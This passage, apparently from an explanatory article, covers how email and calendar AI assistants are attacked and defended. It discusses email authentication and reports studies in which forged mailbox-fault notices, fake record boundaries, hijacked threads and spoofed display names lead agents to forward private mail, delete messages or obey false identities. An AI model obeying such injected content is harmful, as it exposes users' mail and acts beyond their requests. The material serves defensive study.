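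David C therefore advises developers to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. Applied literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from checking the user's calendar for a meeting time the stranger proposed, because the stranger cannot read that calendar. The rule is a good starting point, but useful assistants will need exceptions.

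### Language models as judges of ordinary phishing

An assistant might also serve as an extra filter, since a model can judge whether an email is phishing. Litvak tested how much these judgements depend on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The emails were ordinary phishing aimed at people, with no instructions for an assistant.

The test set had 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all written by a language model. The phishing emails contained real malicious addresses from public lists. Eleven models each decided whether to follow the link in every email under ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions. The table gives the averages across all models for six general prompts.

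| System prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance productivity and safety | 30% | 30% |
| Trust routine workplace mail | 37% | 32% |
| Be helpful, avoid restrictions | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Work efficiently | 55% | 26% |

Some individual models varied far more. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first and 97% when it stressed efficiency. That is worrying because, as Litvak points out, a company could easily choose the efficiency prompt for an office assistant.

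Litvak then wrote more specific prompts, including one with the instruction to check mainly whether the link led to the sender's own domain. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail. But an attacker can register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the sender's address and the link. The test set included 73 phishing emails like this. With the same prompt, the models caught an average of 43.1% of them, compared with 84.6% of the other phishing emails. With minimal instructions, the models caught 81.2% of the 73, so the specific instruction had made them worse at detecting these emails.

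According to Litvak, 98% of the longer explanations for these misses cited the matching domains. The paper's breakdown gives 65%, and the higher figure probably includes phrases such as "no red flags". Either way, most of the explanations relied on a feature the attacker controlled.

Another prompt let the model overrule a domain match if something else looked wrong. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 76.7% of the 73 emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but blocked 67.6%. An operator who changes the model therefore has to test the prompt again.

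The low false-positive rates also depend on the test set. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the link led to the sender's own domain, but real colleagues often link to other sites, for example to share a document. When Litvak tested the models on 100 legitimate emails with such links, the domain-matching prompt caused GPT-4o-mini to block 72% of them and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to block 89%.

Half of the emails in the main test were phishing, which is also far from normal. GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate ones. If phishing made up one email in 100, those rates would mean blocking about 38 legitimate emails for every nine phishing emails caught, which no company would accept from its mail gateway.

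Litvak argues that prompts alone cannot solve the problem, because an email does not reliably show facts such as the age of the sender's domain. The argument is convincing, but the supporting experiment is weak. Litvak retested three models on ten phishing emails that all three had already missed, and they let through seven to nine of them. Because the emails were selected this way, the retest cannot show how often such failures occur. The study also left out sender authentication and the user's past correspondence, and it used fast, inexpensive models. A current assistant with more information might do considerably better.

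### Which conventional controls remain useful

A gateway still reduces how many hostile messages an assistant can read. It also has information that Litvak's models lacked, such as a domain's reputation and the result of opening a link in a sandbox. Litvak recommends giving assistants access to such information.

Microsoft has also extended its email gateway, Defender, to detect injected instructions in incoming mail, a change it announced to administrators in July in *MC1422060* (2026). Defender treats these messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The feature was in public preview that summer, and Microsoft revised the release timetable on 2 September.

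Quarantine is the right response because it acts before the assistant can retrieve the message. Recognising a hostile message is harder, and David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases. The filter also covers only incoming mail. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* notes that the filter does not make files, Teams messages or web pages safe for an assistant to read.

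Companies also need to check which mail the assistant can read. Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has delegated access to, and some of these, such as a customer service address, accept mail from anyone. Messages in the Junk folder are still in the mailbox, so the operator should exclude that folder from the assistant's searches unless the user asks for it.

Blocking external images is also still worthwhile, both in the mail program and in the assistant's answers. It would have closed the main route for data leaks in both EFAIL and EchoLeak, although later Copilot leaks through file storage and code show that other routes exist.

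Finally, David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal it early. Radware, for example, needed several attempts to make ShadowLeak work. But a careful attacker would make those attempts on their own account, so the victim's logs would contain only the version that worked.

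## What does a verified sender prove?

When a mail server marks a message as authenticated, it has confirmed that the owner of a domain, such as a company, authorised the use of that domain in the sender's address. It has not identified the person who wrote the message or checked its claims, though developers can easily assume that "verified" means it has. The result still helps an assistant distinguish a real supplier's email from one with a forged address.

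### How SPF, DKIM and DMARC work

The basic delivery protocol does not check the address in the "From" field. Three other protocols let the receiving server check the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Each relies on records that domain owners publish in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory of internet domains.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. *FakeBehalf* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope's return address and compares it with the sending server's network address. But the "From" field can contain a different domain. An attacker can publish a list for their own domain, send from a listed server and pass SPF, while "From" shows a bank's address.

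With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the message body and signs it together with selected header fields, using a private key. It adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the message. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

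Any domain can sign any message, though, so the attacker can validly sign the forged bank message with their own domain. The signature may also leave out parts that an assistant reads. Kucherawy (2019), in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status*, points out that DKIM does not require the signature to cover the subject, so someone could rewrite an unsigned subject without invalidating the signature.

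DMARC connects both results to the "From" address. According to Herr and Levine, in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the receiving server first looks for a DMARC policy that applies to the "From" domain. If one exists, the message passes when

$$(\text{SPF passes} \land d_{\text{SPF}} \sim d_{\text{From}}) \lor (\text{DKIM passes} \land d_{\text{DKIM}} \sim d_{\text{From}})$$

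where each $d$ is a domain and $\sim$ means that two domains are aligned. Under strict alignment, they must be identical. Under relaxed alignment, which satisfies nearly all domain owners, they only need to belong to the same organisation's domain. For example, news.example.com aligns with foo.example.com but not with foo.example.net. The forged bank email now fails, because neither of the attacker's passes is for a domain aligned with the bank's.

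Under relaxed alignment, someone who controls the DNS records of a single subdomain, perhaps an outside contractor, can send mail that passes for the whole organisation. Herr and Levine advise owners to be careful about handing over subdomains and to consider strict alignment. Mail can also pass when it is sent through a service that the owner has authorised but that doesn't properly control what its customers send.

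In a DMARC policy, a domain's owner requests that receiving servers do nothing with messages that fail, quarantine them or reject them. Servers must not reject a message solely because of this request, since legitimate mail sometimes fails. Forwarding usually breaks SPF, for example, because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list. An assistant will therefore encounter some mail that failed DMARC, which is a warning sign but not proof of forgery. It will also encounter mail from domains with no policy, for which the result is "none".

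### The DMARC standard now in force

The current DMARC standard is RFC 9989, which the IETF published in May 2026 to replace RFC 7489 from 2015. (RFCs are the IETF's numbered technical documents.) RFC 7489 was only informational, but RFC 9989 and its two companion documents on reporting are on the IETF's Standards Track, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), a notice on the protocol's website.

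The main technical change affects relaxed alignment, which requires a server to know where one organisation's domains end and another's begin. Servers used to consult a public list of endings such as ".com" and ".co.uk", but the old document didn't specify which list to use or how often to update it, so two servers could reach different results for the same message.

The new method is a "DNS tree walk". The server looks for a DMARC policy at the full domain name, then removes the leftmost part and looks again, until it finds a record that marks a boundary or runs out of parts. It skips some parts of very long names to stay within eight queries, because an attacker could otherwise overload the server with names hundreds of parts long. The boundary can still be wrong, and Herr and Levine show how this can let an attacker's mail pass.

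The revision also removed a setting that applied a policy to only a percentage of failing messages, because most servers had applied it inaccurately. A pass still means that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain.

### Reading an Authentication-Results header

The receiving server can record its findings in a header field called Authentication-Results. For an email from a supplier, it might look like this, with invented domains:

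```
Authentication-Results: mx.ourfirm.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=bounce.supplier.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=supplier.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=supplier.example
```

1. **The first line** identifies the service that ran the checks, here the user's own mail server.
2. **The second line** reports that SPF passed for the domain in the envelope's return address. It leaves out the part before the @ sign, which SPF normally does not verify.
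3. **The third line** reports a valid DKIM signature. The "d" stands for the signing domain.
4. **The fourth line** gives the DMARC result for the domain in "From". The signing domain is identical to it, and the envelope domain aligns with it under the relaxed rule. Either match would be enough.

The last line matters most. For the forged bank email, the field would contain two passes (SPF and DKIM, both for the attacker's domain) and one DMARC failure. A program that counted passes, or a model that overlooked the failure, could classify the email as probably genuine.

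The sender can also forge an Authentication-Results field that names the user's server. Kucherawy therefore requires the receiving server to delete any incoming field labelled as its own organisation's before it adds the real one. Fields from other organisations may stay in the message, but the assistant has no reason to trust them. Mail programs should ignore the field until the user or an administrator has confirmed that the server removes forgeries.

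If someone forwards an email as an attachment, the attached email may have its own Authentication-Results field. The receiving server generally leaves that field alone, so it could be old or forged even if it carries that server's name. The assistant's software should read only the field on the outer message.

Ordinary software should do all of this, because a model could mistake an imitation of the field in the body for the real field.

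### What a pass leaves open

DMARC does not cover the display name, which is the name shown next to the address. Anyone can open an account and set its display name to that of the user's boss. A message from that account passes DMARC because the address belongs to the account's domain. A connector that gives the model only display names omits the only part of the sender's identity that the server checked.

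Lookalike domains can pass too. Kucherawy's example is examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Its owner can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and the server will accurately report that examp1e.com authorised the message. Such domains are cheap to register, so a pass from an unfamiliar domain is weak evidence of good intentions.

A pass also does not identify a person within a domain. Herr and Levine state that the underlying checks do not validate the part before the @ sign. Whether one employee can send mail as another depends on the company's own mail system. Mail sent from a hijacked employee account comes from the right server with the right signature. The senders of the Google Calendar phishing campaign in August 2026 used hijacked accounts this way.

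The "From" field can be ambiguous because the format allows it to hold several addresses, for messages from a group. The CERT Coordination Center's security notice *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (VU#517845, 2025) describes how an attacker with a real account can use unusual punctuation to put a second person's address in the field. Many mail programs show only the last address, and the sending server may sign the message, so it passes authentication but appears to come from the wrong person.

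The notice covers 56 companies and software projects. It lists Microsoft as affected, seven others as unaffected and the remaining 48, including Google and Apple, as unknown. Google replied that it was planning changes. Fastmail, listed as unaffected, quarantines messages with an ambiguous "From" field, but found in testing that other signals sometimes overrode the quarantine.

Herr and Levine suggest that servers which accept mail with several authors should run DMARC on every domain in the "From" field and apply the strictest policy among the domains that fail. That would not help with the example in the notice, where both addresses have the same domain and would pass. An assistant's software should treat any message with more than one "From" address as unverified. Users would lose little, since most such messages are abusive or unwanted.

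A related weakness is that no standard check verifies the optional "Sender" field, which names someone who sends a message on the author's behalf, such as a secretary. Ma and colleagues sent emails with a forged "Sender" field to accounts at 16 mail providers, and the emails reached the inbox at all of them. They also showed 50 people emails with different information about who had sent them. Misleading information led half of the participants to believe that a forged email was legitimate.

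Ma and colleagues then designed six attacks that made the forged sender appear to be the author. They counted an attack as successful only if, twice in a row, the email reached the inbox, the mail program displayed the false author and nothing on screen exposed the attacker's address. Half of the providers and all 20 mail programs they tested were vulnerable to these attacks.

DMARC's designers decided against checking the "Sender" field. They argued that mail programs treat it inconsistently, so an attacker could satisfy the check with a field the recipient never sees. They also considered the field unreliable in practice and thought a second identity would make it unclear whose policy applied. These are good reasons for a mail standard, and they imply that an assistant's connector should either leave the field out or mark it as unverified.

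The verified domain may belong to someone other than the author of the text. A colleague's genuine email can quote a stranger, and a support system's notification can contain whatever a customer typed into a form. Many mailing lists replace the author's address with their own so that messages pass DMARC, and the check then verifies the list's domain. The IETF's Authenticated Received Chain is designed to preserve the original result, but Herr and Levine note that it is not widely used.

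### A sender record outside the message

A false display name has already deceived an AI agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks attacking agents in a live laboratory environment, where the agents could use email and messaging platforms and receive messages from both their owners and other people. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) summarises a case in which someone impersonated another person by changing a display name and moving between channels, resulting in "full compromise of the agent's identity and governance structure". He also reports that agents obeyed shutdown instructions from a false identity.

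The remedy is for software outside the message to write a sender record. For email, the record would contain the exact address, the DMARC result from the user's own server and whether the user has corresponded with that address before. For chat, it would contain the account's permanent identifier, which stays the same when the display name changes. The display name could be kept for readability, but treated only as text the sender chose.

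Kucherawy proposed something similar for mail in 2019. The receiving server could pass authentication results through a separate channel and store them alongside the message instead of writing them into it. An outsider would then have no field to forge. A company that runs both the mailbox and the assistant is well placed to do this.

Maiti's design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company includes "trusted metadata envelopes" and labels for untrusted content. Maiti, who also runs a security company, claims that the full design covers all 11 attack patterns from Shapira and colleagues' study, but he bases this on matching each pattern to a control. The four serious problems his audit found during the 90-day deployment concerned exposed passwords and keys, so they are not evidence that the envelopes stop impersonation.

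The idea is sound even without that evidence, as long as software also makes the decisions that depend on identity. If the model gets an accurate record but decides whether the sender may cancel a meeting, a persuasive message can still cause it to ignore the record.

### Identity in calendars and shared files

A calendar invitation names an organiser, but the sender's software fills in that field. An invitation from another provider usually arrives as an email with the event data inside. DMARC checks only the email's "From" address, so a message can pass for one domain while the event names an organiser at another. This can be innocent, because the iCalendar format lets one person send invitations for another. The assistant's software should compare the two addresses and record the organiser as unverified if they differ.

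Evidence of who sent an invitation is stronger within a single calendar service, because the organiser had to sign in. The sign-in identifies the account that created the event, but does not show whether the account's owner was in control of it. Organisers can also edit an event after the user accepts it, so accepting a harmless invitation does not mean approving the text the assistant reads later.

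File stores also identify people by their accounts and can record who made each edit or comment. The assistant can use these records only if the connector passes them on. If the owner has allowed anyone with the link to edit, some passages may have no named author.

Document properties and file-sharing emails are also weaker evidence of authorship than they seem. Anyone can type a name into the author field of a document before uploading it. The email announcing a shared file often comes from the file service's own domain, so a DMARC pass verifies the service and not the person who shared the file.

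### Using identity to decide what the assistant sees

The simplest way to use a verified identity is with a sender allowlist, a list of addresses whose mail the assistant may read. The operator can keep all other mail out of the assistant's input. This greatly reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack. It would have kept out the EchoLeak email, for example, unless the attacker had controlled a listed account.

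The list should match the full address and require a DMARC pass, since an address without a pass may be forged. Listing a whole domain can be reasonable for a small supplier, but listing a free mail provider's domain would admit anyone who opens an account there.

The main argument against allowlists is that much important mail comes from strangers. A salesperson needs to hear from new customers, and a hospital may write to a patient for the first time. A strict list would also exclude some mail from known people, because forwarded messages can fail DMARC. Even a listed sender can have their account hijacked or unknowingly pass on hostile text.

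Google Calendar's setting for automatically adding invitations involves the same trade-off. Limiting it to known senders excludes most strangers but not hijacked accounts. Adding an invitation only after the user responds is the safest choice for the calendar, but an assistant that searches mail can still read the invitation email in the mailbox. Users who restrict what an assistant can read from either the calendar or the mailbox should therefore restrict both.

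An allowlist makes most sense for work the assistant does unprompted or across the whole mailbox, such as a daily summary or a search for background material. The assistant could then report how many messages it left out. When the user asks about a particular message from a stranger, the assistant has to read it, so protection has to come from limits on what the assistant can do next.

### Using identity as a label

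The assistant can also admit a message and label it with the sender's verified identity. This loses no mail. If a summary notes that a message is the first from an unfamiliar domain, the user has a reason to be careful. The label also lets ordinary software apply different rules to different senders.

A label is much less effective if only the model acts on it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested this in *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) with agents that choose software packages from a catalogue. In each of 72 pairs of packages, one publisher's description contained a false statement about the competing package, for example that its developers had stopped maintaining it. The description contained no instructions, and the publisher used its own genuine account.

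The false statement succeeded in all 72 cases without a defence, and again in all 72 when the researchers presented each description as a statement by its publisher. The agent repeated who had made the claim but still relied on it. With a valid digital signature, the false statement still succeeded in 69 cases, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved who had published the package, but the model treated it as evidence for the publisher's claim about someone else.

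These figures do not transfer directly to email, and they vary greatly between models. Across 13 further agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%. Some labels also work better than the plain one. The strongest label the researchers could build left 4.2% of the attack's effect, but it disturbed more honest choices than deleting the false sentence did. The experiment still shows that an accurate label can leave a model's behaviour unchanged, or even make a false claim more convincing.

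Louck and colleagues propose that software should check a publisher's "standing", meaning its right to make claims about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but not declare a competitor's package dead. Software can check this without knowing whether the claim is true, because the catalogue records who owns each package. When the researchers used the check to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices.

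A similar rule could help with email. If a courier's verified address sends new bank details for a supplier, the software could flag the message because the courier isn't entitled to announce them. But a mailbox has no list of who may speak about what, and colleagues routinely write about each other for legitimate reasons. The rule would also accept new bank details from the supplier's own hijacked account, since the supplier is entitled to announce them. The rule is best suited to a few facts that could cause serious losses if wrong, such as account numbers, for which a company already keeps a list of responsible contacts.

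### Letting a verified sender give orders

Letting the sender tell the assistant what to do is the riskiest use of a verified identity. It is clearly wrong as a default, because passing every check does not give a sender authority over the assistant.

But users can lend their authority to others. Suppose an executive's human assistant manages her diary. He emails her account to ask that Thursday's meeting move to Friday, and she wants the AI assistant to move it without asking her. If the AI assistant refused all instructions sent by email, she would have to repeat his request herself, even though she has delegated her scheduling to him. Users who email themselves tasks from a phone would also have to repeat their requests.

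Email is a poor way for an executive's human assistant to give orders to her AI assistant. DMARC verifies the company's domain, so it can't tell the human assistant from a colleague whom the mail system lets send from his address. The "Sender" field exists for people who write on someone's behalf, but nobody checks it. His email may also quote a stranger's message, and software can't always separate the quotation from his own words. A criminal who takes over his account can operate the executive's AI assistant as well as deceive her.

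It is safer for the executive's delegate to sign in with his own account and type the request. Common mail and calendar services let one person give another access to a mailbox or calendar. When he signs in, the service knows which account made the request and what the executive has allowed that account to do. The AI assistant should then use only the rights she granted him. If she lets him edit her calendar but not send mail in her name, his requests should have the same limits. The messages he asks it to read are still untrusted, just as they would be if she had asked.

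Some people will still want to delegate by email, and a narrow version is defensible. The executive would enter one exact address in the assistant's settings and choose a few actions that are easy to undo, such as moving internal meetings. Software would require a DMARC pass and a single "From" address, and would ignore attachments and any message with quoted text. Requests for any other action, such as a payment or a reply to someone outside the company, would reach her as suggestions.

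## Which metadata can the assistant believe?

Every email in a mailbox has two times. The sender's software writes one into the "Date" field, and the user's mail server records the other when the message arrives. The sender can set the "Date" field to any value, so an assistant that sorts messages or works out deadlines should use the server's time. Other metadata can also be classified by who writes it.

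| Metadata | Who writes it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sender | Treat it as part of the message text |
| Date | Sender | Report it, but use the arrival time for ordering |
| Reply address | Sender | Show it to the user if it differs from "From" |
| Thread references | Sender | Take them as a hint that the message is a reply, not as proof |
| File names | Sender | Use them only as descriptions |
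| Declared file types | Sender | Have software identify the type from the file's content |
| Arrival time | User's server | Use it for ordering and deadlines |
| Folder | User's server | Use it to locate a message, not to judge its safety |
| Message number | User's server | Use it to specify which message a tool should act on |
| Storage quota | User's server | Look it up there and ignore figures in messages |

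Senders can influence some of the server's values. Software that imports old mail may copy the sender's date into the arrival time. If a user's rule files every message with "invoice" in the subject, the sender effectively chooses the folder. Developers should also not confuse the server's message number with the "Message-ID" in the header, which the sender's software writes and anyone can copy.

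Users rarely see all of these fields. Mail programs normally don't display thread references, for example. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injections, counts injected text as hidden if the user's view leaves it out, even if another view would display it. An assistant that asks the user to check a message should therefore display the fields it relied on.

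*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats whatever the service or tool generates as trusted, including the sender's address and a calendar event's start time. This is too generous, because an unauthenticated "From" address may be forged, and the organiser chooses the start time even though the calendar service stores it.

Even a genuine field can contain a value that serves the attacker. *SPILLWAY* (2026), which proposes a defence that controls which addresses an assistant may act on, tested it against hostile emails sent from the attacker's own address, so that address reached the assistant in a genuine sender field. The defence stopped all 126 attacks, but the undefended assistant carried out only one of them, so the result is weak evidence that the defence works.

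### How a stranger can join a conversation

In the message format that Resnick describes, an email normally has a unique identifier called a Message-ID. A reply's "In-Reply-To" field contains the identifier of the message it answers, and its "References" field lists the identifiers of earlier messages in the conversation. Mail programs use these fields to group messages into threads. The basic mail protocols do not check whether the sender received the messages listed.

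An attacker who knows the Message-ID of one email in a conversation can copy it into the In-Reply-To and References fields of a new email and repeat the conversation's subject. Many mail programs will then place the new email in the existing thread. Anyone who has taken part in the conversation has these identifiers, and so does a criminal who has broken into a participant's mailbox. Some programs also group messages by subject, so correctly guessing the subject may be enough. The attacker can send the email from their own domain, and it will pass DMARC.

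When the assistant fetches an email thread, it receives any message an attacker has added along with the real ones. If the user asks what a supplier has agreed to, the assistant has to detect that one message came from a different address. The attacker can also include fake quoted messages below the new one that seem to show the user approving a payment.

Ordinary software can compare each sender's verified address with those of the earlier participants in an email thread and label any newcomer. It should not remove newcomers' messages, because people often add a colleague to a conversation. It can also check whether the user really wrote a quoted message by looking for the original in the Sent folder. Neither check helps if the attacker controls a participant's account, and the Sent folder is weaker evidence if the assistant can send mail without the user's approval.

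### A false message inside a real one

An email tool typically returns each message as a record with named fields for the sender, subject and body. In an attack Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a false sender. Ordinary software still finds one message, because it follows exact rules about where a field ends. The model has no such rules and may read the message as two.

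Choi and colleagues confirmed that the attack works on ChatGPT and Claude when they are connected to a mailbox. When the user asked who had sent the message, the assistant named the false sender. The researchers first had to get the models to reveal how they receive mail records, which an attacker may not always be able to do.

Another test gave six models records that included emails, calendar events and files. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, depending on the model. The imitation did not have to be exact. With GPT-5.2, the attack worked about as well when the imitation used the wrong kind of quotation marks.

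Removing all suspicious punctuation from the sender's text reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. It also damaged web addresses and file paths, so the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Adding a random code to the names of the genuine fields and telling the model to trust only fields with that code worked better. The attacks again succeeded in at most 3% of cases, and most models lost little accuracy.

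The random codes were less effective in a simulated assistant that used GPT-5.2 for complete tasks. They reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, while utility fell slightly, from 86.5% to 83.3%. The remaining attacks added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction that the assistant included in a total. Software should therefore count and add the items itself, using the original records.

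In the same simulated assistant, conventional injected commands succeeded only 0.2% of the time, even without an added defence. GPT-5.2 had evidently learned to ignore most commands in fetched text but still accepted false information about where the text came from.

### Forged notices from the mail system

The current version of *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu et al., 2026) describes attack emails that gave false information about the mailbox itself. They looked like technical fault notices, for example about a full mailbox or a failed delivery. Each email cited a supposed handling rule to explain why an action the attacker wanted, such as deleting or forwarding mail, would fix the forged fault.

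The email gives the assistant a reason to do something else before the user's request, without telling it to abandon that request. If a user asked for a summary of the latest email, for example, the assistant would conclude that it had to repair the mailbox first.

The researchers tested six models in four software frameworks for building assistants. For each model and each of four goals, they wrote five emails with the help of a language model and tried each one in all four frameworks. Of the 480 trials, 353 (73.54%) succeeded.

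| Attacker's goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Give the user a false answer | 79.17% |
| Send private mail to the attacker | 76.67% |
| Delete mail or fill the mailbox with drafts | 70.83% |
| Send phishing mail to the user's contacts | 67.50% |

Attacks using forged faults succeeded 57.50% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and 85.00% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2, the least resistant. They succeeded 72.50% of the time against GPT-5.2, even though it had resisted nearly all injected commands in Choi and colleagues' test, which used different tasks and software.

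Four older attack templates, which try to make the assistant follow a competing instruction, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. Attacks that a language model wrote in the style of a mail administrator succeeded in 22.50%. The best automated search method reached 33.13%, but it developed its attacks on Vicuna-13B, a much older and weaker model. The comparison with the templates is fair, but an attacker who developed attacks on a current model might narrow the gap with the search methods.

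Most of the effect came from the forged fault. The success rate fell to 23.13% without it, and to 40.42% when the researchers removed only the explanation. Two reviewers read the models' visible reasoning in all 353 successful attacks. In every case, the model treated the fault as real and dealt with it before the user's request. Of the 127 failed attacks, 48 failed because the model rejected the fault or the proposed remedy, and 12 because the assistant asked for confirmation or further authorisation.

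Existing spam filters may not recognise these emails. Wu and colleagues tested the four most downloaded public classifiers for spam and phishing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Each flagged between 6 and 11 of the 120 different emails (5% to 9%). The classifiers detect signs of fraud against people, such as requests for passwords, which these emails didn't need. The test did not include a commercial mail gateway or a filter designed to find prompt injections.

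### All 63 applications

The researchers then attacked 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, using test mailboxes. The goal was always to send private mail to the attacker. They tested every application on Gmail with all six models, for 378 combinations, and tested the applications with GPT-5.2 on up to ten mail services, for 492 combinations. Every attack eventually succeeded, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the first group and 1.89 in the second.

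The total of 870 combinations seems to count the 63 applications with GPT-5.2 and Gmail twice, since they appear in both groups with the same number of attempts. Without the duplicates, there would be 807 combinations, still far more than in any other test of this kind described so far.

The 100% figure also depends on repeated attempts. In the Gmail group, the researchers needed 696 attempts for 378 successes, so a single email worked about 54% of the time. This lower rate gives users little protection, because an attacker can easily send a second email.

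The sample was public software projects, many of them popular, and did not include the large commercial assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 57 of the applications, the assistant could act without asking the user. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations, so in real use a user who read the request carefully might have stopped an attack.

Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors. Of these, 22 have acknowledged it, and the reports have led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. The flaws had still not been fixed when the researchers published the current version of their paper, so they withheld the details.

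### Which defences stopped the forged notices

The researchers repeated the 480 trials with each of 11 defences.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Labels that mark email text as coming from outside | 350 | 72.92% |
| A warning not to let email override the user's task | 348 | 72.50% |
| Markers around the email text | 347 | 72.29% |
| The user's request repeated after the email | 342 | 71.25% |
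| A language model that looks for injections | 341 | 71.04% |
| A detector for attempts to override instructions | 337 | 70.21% |
| A detector for unverified claims about the mailbox | 334 | 69.58% |
| A warning about unverified claims about the mailbox | 291 | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | 0 | 0.00% |

The general warnings, markers and detectors made almost no difference. Most attacks still worked even when the model was explicitly warned not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox. The model still had to determine whether a fault was real using only the text of the email.

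The figure for the third detector is not a fair measure of detection. When it judged an email high-risk, the software added a warning but still passed the email to the assistant. The detector may have recognised many of the attacks without the assistant heeding the warning.

AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether the assistant's reasoning and proposed action fit the user's request. It can miss an action that looks necessary to fulfil that request. Progent limits which tools the assistant may call and which values it may pass to them. Choi and colleagues tested both against their own attack. AlignmentCheck hardly reduced the attack's success rate, from 49.1% to 45.4%. With Progent, 22.2% of attacks succeeded.

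### How to check a claim with the mail provider

Wu and colleagues built EmailStateGuard, software that runs outside the model and checks a proposed action before the assistant can carry it out. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains a false notice that the mailbox is full, and the assistant proposes to delete old messages.

1. **Find the claim.** The deletion depends on the mailbox being full, so the software has to check this first.
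2. **Ask the provider.** The software signs in to the user's mail account and requests the storage figures. It uses IMAP, a standard protocol for reading mailboxes, or the provider's own interface.
3. **Compare.** If the server reports that the mailbox is half empty, the software blocks the deletion. It also blocks the deletion if it cannot verify the claim.
4. **Check the action.** If the mailbox really is full, the software checks whether the user's task allows the tool, the recipient and the extent of the action, and whether the action is a reasonable response. The user asked only for a summary, so the software still blocks the deletion.

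The same method works for other faults. The software can check with the server whether a folder is available or how many messages it contains. It can also search for the server's own record of a failed delivery. In every case, the evidence comes through a connection that the sender of the email does not control.

The second check is essential because an attacker can cause a real fault. An attacker can fill a mailbox with very large attachments, or send mail to a nonexistent address with the user's address as the envelope sender, so that another server returns a genuine failure notice to the user. That notice may quote the attacker's text. A full mailbox justifies telling the user, but not forwarding private mail to an unknown address as a backup.

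Developers can apply the method beyond mail faults. If an email mentions a meeting change, the software can look up the event in the calendar. If a message refers to a file the user supposedly shared, the software can check the file store's record of who has access.

### How much the zero proves

No successful attacks in 480 trials does not mean a success rate of exactly zero. If the true rate were $p$ and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{480}$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual one-sided upper bound:

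$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/480} \approx 0.6\%$$

But the trials were not fully independent, because the researchers used each of the 120 emails in four frameworks. If an email always had the same result in all four, there would be only 120 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 2.5%.

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Wu and colleagues designed EmailStateGuard to stop their own attack, and they report no test with an attacker who knew about the defense and adapted the emails. Such an attacker could use a real fault, make a claim the provider can't check, or choose an action that fits the user's task.

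Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, studies an attack in which forged entries in an assistant's memory cause it to treat a safety step as already completed. A defence called SENTINEL looks for suspicious signals in the text of the entries. In an adaptive test, Kim gave a language model the list of signals and had it reword the forgeries, after which SENTINEL offered no protection on any model tested. Kim's own defence uses a record of what actually happened, which rewording cannot change. This is some indirect evidence for checking facts outside the text, but the test did not involve mail, and Kim built the defence that performed better.

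Wu and colleagues do not report results for EmailStateGuard's two checks separately, so it is also unclear which one produced the zero. The check against the task might have stopped most of the attacks by itself, because the users in the tests had not asked for mail to be deleted or forwarded. The paper gives no figure for utility either, so readers cannot tell how often the software would block legitimate work, such as deleting old newsletters when the mailbox really is full.

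The result for one of the four goals, giving the user a false answer, may also not apply to many assistants. The test assistant gave its false answer through a tool for displaying text, which EmailStateGuard could block. Many assistants write their answers directly, so a developer would have to check those answers as well to get the same result.

The 0% figure is therefore good evidence that checking with the provider stops forged faults of this kind, but it does not show that the check prevents prompt injection in general. An independent test with an adaptive attacker and ordinary office tasks would be more informative than further trials with the same emails.

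### Claims the provider cannot confirm

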